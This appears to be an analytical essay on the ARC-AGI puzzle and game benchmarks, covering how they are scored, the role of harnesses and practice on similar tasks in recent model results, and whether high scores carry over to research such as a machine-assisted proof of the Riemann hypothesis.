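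People who favour the first response can point to FLAN, which got better at unfamiliar tasks as its training became more varied. If practice environments work the same way, a large enough collection could produce general skill even though people made each one for a particular purpose. But FLAN's unfamiliar tasks were short text exercises, which differ from one another much less than running a software project for a month differs from a programming contest. To test whether variety is enough, a developer could withhold a whole type of work from training, add other types a few at a time, and see whether performance on the withheld type keeps rising.

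## What the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles showed

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that nobody could prepare for any one of them. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 solved none of them. By December 2026 the best system had solved 91% of a harder set that its developer had never seen. Developers can't fix failures one by one on puzzles they haven't seen, so such fixes alone can't explain the rise. The ARC organisers believe part of it came from training on similar puzzles, which developers can do in huge numbers.

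### The format

In one of the original puzzles, every grid is three squares by three, and each row of the input has one grey square and two black ones. In the first example, the grey square is on the right in the top row, in the middle in the second row and on the left in the bottom row. In the output, those rows are green, yellow and red. A few more examples show other arrangements of the grey squares. The position of the grey square in each row determines the colour of the whole row in the output. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce the output.

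People see the puzzles as coloured squares, while language models usually receive them as digits. For the first example, the input rows would be 005, 050 and 500, and the output rows 333, 444 and 222. The choice of colours is arbitrary. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) point out in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* that a solver never needs to know how real colours behave, such as which two make orange.

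A few examples never determine a rule completely. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, discuss a program that makes new examples of the grey-square puzzle with wider grids, where the colour depends on which third of the row contains the odd square. That rule also fits the original examples, but a solver would have little reason to think of it. Solving a puzzle therefore means finding the rule that would seem natural to a person.

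Other puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 squares, and each follows a different rule. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every square is right. No puzzle requires language or school subjects. Chollet and colleagues assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist, that one shape can be inside another, and how to count a few things. Children typically acquire this knowledge before age four, so differences in schooling should matter little.

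ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public puzzles, half for training and half for evaluation. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the organisers also keep 100 private puzzles for competitions and, since mid-2024, have used another 100 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models. A commercial model runs on its developer's computers, so testers have to send the puzzles there, and the developer could in principle keep them. Competition entries run offline on the organisers' computers, so the private puzzles stay there.

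Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one. Most people do less well. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that online workers in one study averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives that average as 77%, which is close to the study's result for the easier training puzzles.

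For the newer ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tested more than 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. The average person scored 60%. Vahdati and colleagues list human performance as 100%, but that is the combined score of a group whose members each solved different puzzles, so the average is a fairer comparison for a single model.

### From program search to o3

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles without a language model. Programmers wrote a library of small operations, such as rotating a grid or filling in a shape. Software then tried combinations of these operations until one turned every example input into its output. Most of the insight came from the people who wrote the library. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this approach dominated for the next three years.

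Language models did much worse when they had to answer directly. GPT-4o still scored only 5% in 2024. In June of that year Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short Python programs per puzzle, each a guess at the rule. A script checked the programs against the puzzle's examples, and GPT-4o revised some of the more promising failures. The answer came from a vote among the programs that passed. Greenblatt reported about 50% on public puzzles, and the method later scored about 43% on the semi-private set.

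Sampling works so well here because the examples allow a computer to check each guess. If one program in 2,000 is right, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success in 8,000 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^8,000 ≈ 98%

So GPT-4o could write correct programs for many rules, even though its first attempt at them was almost never right. This weakens Chollet's claim from the same summer that language models could hardly compose new programs. However, Greenblatt had designed the search, and it needed thousands of guesses where a person needs a few.

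The leading entry in the 2024 competition scored 53.5% on the private set with test-time training, which trains the network further on each new puzzle before it answers. The software treats one of the puzzle's examples as the test, makes many variants by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly trains the network on them.

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In the announcement, which Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". Vahdati and colleagues put the cost of the higher score at $4,500 per puzzle. If cost rose in proportion to computing, the lower score would have cost about $26 per puzzle. The extra computing roughly halved the failures, but each doubling added only 1.6 points on average.

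OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. This was training on the test task rather than contamination, since the organisers publish those puzzles for people to learn from and the hidden puzzles follow different rules. But it makes the comparison with GPT-4o harder to interpret, because OpenAI would have had to test a version of o3 without this practice to find out how many of the 70 extra points came from it. The headline results also came from a system that customers couldn't buy. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 53% at its medium setting.

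### The harder puzzles

Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning, and a computer can find many of the rules by brute force. In March 2025 the organisers released ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver often has to apply several rules in order or work out from the context which rule applies. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The next month o3 scored no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

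The table shows the scores since then. The last row comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the other rows come from Chollet and colleagues and from Vahdati and colleagues. The two competition winners' scores are from the private test, and the commercial models' scores are from the semi-private test.

| | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3% or less | |
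| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | 91.25% | |

The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points without changing the model. Poetiq's harness prompts the model for a solution, checks the solution against the examples and returns it to the model for improvement, much as Greenblatt's script did. Google's Deep Think mode does more of this work within the model's reasoning. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro generated 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think generated 138,000.

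The cost of running models on ARC-AGI-1 fell sharply. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% at $1.88. Claude Opus 4.6 thus beat o3's score at less than a two-thousandth of the price. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the drop in cost between o3 and GPT-5.2 to running fewer attempts in parallel.

The survey also describes a "performance cliff", in which every kind of system did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and takes this as a sign that AI has a fundamental difficulty with combining rules. But people also take ten times as long on the new puzzles, and the organisers had designed them to defeat the AI systems of the time. The gap had also nearly closed by the time the survey appeared, since Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

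In December 2026 four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the Grand Prize, on the competition's private set. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms the winning score of 91.25%. The competition allows very little computing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, about 42 cents each.

One strong entry worked rather like Greenblatt's method with a better model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which copies of an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, wrote and tested programs in separate workspaces while another part of the system inspected and revised their answers. It scored 87.2% on the competition's public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics processors. Frieder attributes the result to the combined effect of many design and training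 choices.

Leaked answers almost certainly don't explain the competition scores, because the private puzzles were never public and the systems had no internet access. Practice on similar puzzles could still explain them.

### Fluid intelligence or dense practice

The organisers hold that reasoning models have some real fluid intelligence, mainly because of when scores rose. Between 2020 and 2024 developers trained models on vastly more text, yet scores on ARC-AGI-1 hardly moved until models began to reason at length before answering. Models without extended reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. If solving the puzzles mostly required recalling text, the extra text should have raised scores much earlier.

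The timing is good evidence that the work a model does during the test matters. It can't show how general that work is, because developers introduced long reasoning together with reinforcement learning, and that training may have included similar puzzles.

A developer can have a model invent new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeat the cycle. After millions of puzzles, a hidden one would probably resemble several that the model had practised, leaving it little to work out. Chollet had worried about this in his interview with Patel. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it believes this has happened with leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

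Competitors openly train their models this way. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%. The training helped, but their 4-billion-parameter model still scored far below the average person.

The organisers' evidence for leading commercial models is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The model had received grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, and it wrote: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's software uses those colours for 3 and 6. Two different colours picked at random from ARC's ten would both match only one time in 90, so the model had almost certainly learned the code from its training data.

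But the model could have learned which digit stands for which colour without dense practice. The puzzles have been on the public web since 2019, along with many papers and programs that spell out the code. A model that had only read these might also recognise the format. Suppose a model with dense practice would mention the colours in 90% of such cases, and a model that had only read about ARC would do so in 45%. Seeing a model mention the colours would then only double the odds that it had dense practice.

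A model that recognises the puzzle format could score higher even without practice. In their 2025 study, Beger, Yi and colleagues asked Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain a puzzle in which the top and bottom objects disappear. The model's answer was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. Someone who knows that the digits are only labels for colours would not consider such a rule.

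Developers' own statements are better evidence of exposure than the colour code. OpenAI made one about o3, and Beger, Yi and Mitchell cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training data. Neither statement includes the number of artificial puzzles the developer added, which the organisers' argument depends on. Testers could learn more by changing the meaning of each digit, or replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols, and checking whether scores fall. This would detect dependence on the familiar code, but not skill that a model had gained from practice and could use with any symbols.

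### New puzzles and new questions

Another check is to test models on new puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generated 1,600 of them about concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle combines a layout, a way of picking out objects and an action on them. They tested only models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the answers right, so its skill goes well beyond the published puzzles. It did best on finding the centre of something (83%) and worst on counting (33%).

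Each puzzle had ten test grids instead of the usual one or two, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that had found the right rule should be able to apply it every time, so many of the correct answers may have come from rules that only sometimes worked, or from applying the right rule carelessly. Mondorf and colleagues have no human scores for these puzzles, so we can't tell from these figures whether people are more consistent. The concepts also come from a collection that had been public since 2023, so heavy practice on similar puzzles could have helped here too.

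Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested whether models that had inferred a rule could use it in several ways. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. On the public training puzzles, three leading commercial models produced the correct output grid 84% to 89% of the time. Those three models and two open ones passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

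Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each test 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time. More tellingly, when a model had written a correct program but failed another test on the same puzzle, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time, so most of these errors did not come from following the stated rule consistently.

On 50 new handmade puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. The new puzzles were also harder, and most models ran at low reasoning settings, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that the models had depended on familiar puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell had checked only that at least one colleague could solve each puzzle in the ordinary way. They didn't give people the five extra tests, so nobody knows how many people would have passed.

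### What very small networks can do

A system that can do nothing but solve ARC puzzles can still score well on them, which is evidence against ARC measuring general intelligence. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won a prize in 2025 for one such system, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. A small network updates the notes several times, then uses them to improve the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

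CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters, and is not trained before the test. For each puzzle, it starts with random parameters and spends about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card looking for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. A short description has to use what the examples have in common, which is often the rule, so it can also fill in the missing output. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

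Others have had similar results for very little money. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, and it solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program search with no neural network, which solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each.

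All these systems beat GPT-4o or o3 on one of the tests, but nobody would call them more generally intelligent than either. Their designers built them for coloured grids, and Chollet's theory counts the knowledge hidden in such a design as priors. An ARC score is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence in a system built for ARC. It is stronger evidence in a model that can also write software and prove theorems, but only if nobody prepared it heavily for the puzzles, which outsiders can't check.

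The small networks also do much worse once the puzzles change. Mondorf and colleagues trained the Tiny Recursive Model from scratch on puzzles from their own generator, and it answered 7% of their new test correctly, against 63% for Qwen3.5-27B. Some of that gap may come from how they trained it. In 2025 ARC-AGI-2 seemed to separate small specialised systems from large general ones in the same way, but Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters had scored 36% on it, more than Gemini 3 Pro had a year earlier.

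## What the ARC-AGI-3 games showed

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading language models all scored below 1%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The benchmark consists of small computer games without instructions, and the games that count towards the score are hidden, so Astra is very unlikely to have succeeded by recalling answers. But it scored 62.7% with a different harness, and outsiders don't know how many similar games it was trained on.

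### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to act to find out what the controls do, which objects matter and what counts as winning, whereas the older ARC puzzles give the solver a few worked examples of the rule. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but players know it only as "tu93", because a descriptive name would give them a hint.

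*ARC-AGI-3* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to make these games. Each has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games assume only core knowledge, which here includes simple physics and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, digits, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Software played the games at random for up to a million moves to check that luck alone wouldn't get a player past any level after the first.

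To keep the games distinct, the studio checked for pairs that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both games and be at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. This check is lenient. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest solution to the harder one, which is at least half the combined length. With the shortest possible programs, the check would therefore catch only pairs that the same program solves without any extra code. Real programs are longer than necessary, so it may have caught a few more.

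ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half the private games are for testing commercial models, and half are for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation wanted the public games to show the format without being good practice for the test.

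Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. As with ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's 100% figure for human performance is a combined result, not a typical person's score.

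### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Thinking and running code are free. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI took, then

level score = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level. If an even number of people finished, it is the higher of the two middle counts. Because the scoring formula squares the ratio of the baseline to the model's action count, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

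Later levels count for more, so the weights in a five-level game are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An agent might, for example, match the baseline on the first two levels, take twice as many actions on the next two and fail the last.

| Level | Baseline actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
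| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Failed | 0 | 0 |

The agent's total is 4.75 out of 15, or about 32% for the game. Without squaring, it would score 43%. A game's score is also capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight, here 10/15 or 67%, so speed on easy levels can't make up for failing hard ones. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

The paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its text gives 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which makes the maximum 132%. An agent that finished every level, but was 15% more efficient than the baseline on levels 1 to 4 and only half as efficient on level 5, would score 96% with the higher maximum and 85% with the lower one. Under the formula, an agent can therefore score close to 100% without matching human efficiency on every level.

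To save money, testers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since such a slow solution would earn at most 4% of the credit for that level. But if stopping the model ends the game, the model also can't score on later levels.

Few people would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from official records of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

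The number of actions corresponds roughly to experience in Chollet's formula for intelligence, because each action gives the player new information about the game. But that formula also divides by prior knowledge, which the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't measure. The score relies on the games being unfamiliar, so a model that had practised thousands of similar ones would look more intelligent than it should.

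### The first scores and the Duke harness

At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. In a six-level game, finishing only the first level at human efficiency earns 1/21 of the credit, or 4.8%. The best of these models averaged about a tenth of that.

The foundation gave every model the same short instruction to win the game, with no tools or special harness. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who design harnesses. To support this policy, it reported an experiment where researchers built harnesses around three public games. The foundation then tested those harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen.

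One harness, from Duke University, let a model use Python code to search the record of its past moves. On a version of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that the performance of such harnesses on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

These two results don't support that conclusion, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on. The harness worked on one new game and not on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent by the Duke team, apparently the same one, at 50.2% on all 25 public games. Even if it scored 100% on the three familiar games, it must have averaged about 43% on the other 22. It may have done worse on the private games, which differ more.

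The TR87 result also shows that a model can score 0% despite having a good deal of ability. The foundation accepts that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and choose sensible moves, since it did both once it had the harness.

By July, several teams reported scores of 99% or 100% on the public games using their own harnesses. In one harness, described by Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program against its past moves and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% this way, compared with 13% in the official test on the same games. Part of the gain came from a rule that allowed a second attempt, with more reasoning, at any game on which the first scored below 80.

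Scores on the public games are poor evidence of general ability, because anyone can study those games before building a harness. To show this, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% by replaying people's moves. General tools didn't necessarily help much. The foundation adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent harness, and gave it memory and the ability to run code, but it scored 5.2%.

### Two settings that tripled a score

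Official scores on the private games rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. OpenAI was puzzled by the low score of its model, Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

ARC Prize had already examined 160 games played by two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to find out why they scored low. It found three recurring patterns of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. When OpenAI's engineers examined Sol's games, they traced much of the confusion to the harness.

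Sol normally reasons in private before it replies, and OpenAI trains it to build on that reasoning later. The official harness discarded the private reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and Sol's brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square, Sol had access to at most the last 42 screens.

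OpenAI changed two settings that it also uses in its own products. One kept Sol's private reasoning between moves, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text.

Sol's 38.3% came from public games, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder private ones. If the new settings had raised Sol's private score in the same proportion, it would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5. The official comparison may also have been unfair to OpenAI, since ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude already had.

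Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's objection. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but thought it fair to use general settings that any customer could turn on. He recognised "a potential parity issue" if developers used different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

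So part of the gap between models and people in spring 2026 came from the way ARC Prize tested the models. Researchers who ask for validation usually worry that high scores overstate a model's ability, but Sol's low score needed checking just as much. But even with those settings, Sol remained about 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself in its replies. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize published the results for each level of reasoning effort.

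| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. A likely explanation is that the harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning, so the model loses any work it does in private.

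With the adapter, the score in the no-reasoning row rose by 61 points, even though the adapter should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain therefore probably came from giving Astra a better record of the game so far.

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have identified how a game works.

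Astra cost much more per game than the human testers did. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses. Chollet's measure leaves out this difference because it counts a system's experience, not how much computing it uses.

In its notes, Astra recorded positions, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the number attached to each verb identifies a coloured mechanism. In a separate test with a harness that could run code, Astra wrote software for each game. For the maze game tu93, it wrote a program to find routes and added others to fight guards, predict patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. These records are good evidence that Astra worked out rules during play, although they can't show how much it already knew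 about similar games.

### Which score counts

OpenAI's launch announcement included a table listing Astra's 99.9% alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had run with two changed settings that "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the table compared the two models under different conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the comparison spread widely, including in launch coverage by The Next Web, which published Constantin's article.

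With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large gain for two months. OpenAI's settings didn't bring Sol anywhere near 99.9%, even on the easier public games. The title of Constantin's article is too strong, because Astra needed both its own abilities and a suitable harness to reach 99.9%.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness score to compare models through the same simple interface, and the adapter score to show what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. It also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which supplies all the necessary information.

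The standard harness treats every model alike, but it disadvantages models trained to rely on private reasoning more than those trained to explain themselves in their replies. Later results from Faisal and from ARC Prize suggest that this matters a lot.

| Model | Standard harness | Higher reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
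| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores in the last column come from the Provider Adapter, though ARC Prize's list doesn't label the harness for Fable 5.2. These scores are all within three points of one another, so the benchmark is saturated under those conditions. With the standard harness, it still separates the models, with Fable 5.2 well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

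The higher score is better evidence about whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The human baseline comes from people who could remember their earlier thoughts from one move to the next. A fair comparison with the standard harness would require players who forgot everything between moves except their own notes, and they would presumably play worse too. The lower score is evidence about the narrower ability to decide what will matter later and write it down.

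### What ARC Prize, Chollet and Marcus made of it

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It did not claim that Astra was a general intelligence, and had warned when it released the games that saturating them would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, was more enthusiastic in a statement for OpenAI's announcement, saying that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark".

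This caution fits the foundation's definition of general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Learning 55 short games efficiently satisfies a small part of that definition. But it meets the condition the foundation set in its paper for beating ARC-AGI-3, which was to match or exceed human efficiency on private games the system had never seen.

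Chollet said that when the games came out, he had expected a leading model to saturate them in about a year, depending on how much developers explicitly targeted them. It took about half that time, and he thought the speed of further progress would surprise many people. If developers had targeted the games heavily, though, the early date would be weaker evidence of general progress.

Gary Marcus responded in a post titled "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra". According to gleem in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, which quotes the post, Marcus thought Astra looked impressive and noted multiple reports that it was a genuine advance, but he wanted to see more. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra created and used such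 models.

Astra's notation and programs fit that description. The games support Marcus if he predicted that a capable system would use symbolic models. But they count against him if he predicted that engineers would have to build a separate symbolic component, because Astra wrote its notation as ordinary output and scored 99.9% without the code-running harness.

### Practice on similar games

The foundation distinguishes two kinds of preparation that could make an ARC-AGI-3 score misleading. A developer could build or train a system around the public games and then test it on them. The official score avoids this problem because it is based only on private games. A developer could also generate large numbers of new games in the same style and train a model on them. Keeping the test games private doesn't prevent this, and the foundation says only that it will try to discount the resulting gains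 "to the extent possible".

Such practice would be easy to arrange. The software that runs the games is public, and a program can detect when a player has won, so a model could practise on new games without human grading. OpenAI's footnote about not targeting ARC-AGI-3 applies to the two settings, not to Astra's training. The semi-private games also have the same small risk of leaking as the semi-private puzzles.

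Astra also improved greatly on some tests very different from these games. OpenAI reports that it scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 22.4% for Sol, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 18.1%. If OpenAI had trained Astra mainly to play such games, we might expect a jump on ARC-AGI-3 alone. Astra hardly improved on other tests, such as LifeSciBench, where it scored 60.3% against Sol's 59.9%. This uneven pattern could result from a general advance that helps most with long, interactive tasks, or from separate training for several kinds of task.

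The evidence from other developers' models is also mixed. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, 83.9% and 81.7%, but on the games Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. If the scores on both tests reflected one general ability, the models' game scores should have been much closer. Sonnet may have had more practice at acting over many steps, in games or in other work such as programming. Different harnesses, which the list doesn't identify, could also explain part of the gap.

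The competition shows more clearly how preparation can help. Its entrants knew the format, could study the public games and designed their systems to play similar ones. Frieder describes an entry in which a compressed open model tries short sequences of actions to test hypotheses about a game. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files it can read later. The system scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard after nine hours on one graphics card, without further training on the test games.

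The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.6%, according to Faisal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored 5.8% in ARC Prize's own tests in October. The two scores come from different models and sets of games, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the preparation helped. But the foundation's early conclusion about harnesses looks wrong, since systems built by people who knew only the public games did well on hidden ones.

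A specialised system can score above 70% on these games, just as specialised systems could score well on the older puzzles. No entrant in the competition has come close to Astra's 99.9%, and the $700,000 grand prize for the games remains unclaimed. But entrants had very little computing power, and a large developer could do much more to prepare a model for such games.

Testers could measure how much Astra depends on practice by giving people and models new games in a different form, such as text or a board of hexagons. If Astra's score fell sharply and people's didn't, practice on grid games would be a likely cause of the difference.

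ARC Prize plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. If the testers use suitable settings from the start, the first scores will be especially informative, because developers will have had little chance to practise for the new format.

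## Whether high scores carry over to work outside the test

In mathematics, high scores have carried over to research. In 2026 models proved several famous theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. In programming and other paid work, models usually score lower when people judge the results than when automatic tests are used, and success varies greatly with the kind of task. Much of the evidence on paid work comes from models at least a year old.

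### Theorems with no proof to memorise

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that starts as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. According to the Riemann hypothesis, the function is zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a smooth formula.

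On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers certified it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs checked the proof. One of these programs checked 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results and found no errors (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This was a far stricter test than most benchmarks, which check only a final answer.

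Claude can't have recalled a finished proof, because nobody had published one. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had shown colleagues a draft proof of more than 900 pages, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a different approach that is far from ready. Claude did rely on stored knowledge. The proof uses many published results, and Alpöge calls it a descendant of an older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. But Claude combined known pieces into a new argument, which Chollet said in 2024 language models could hardly do.

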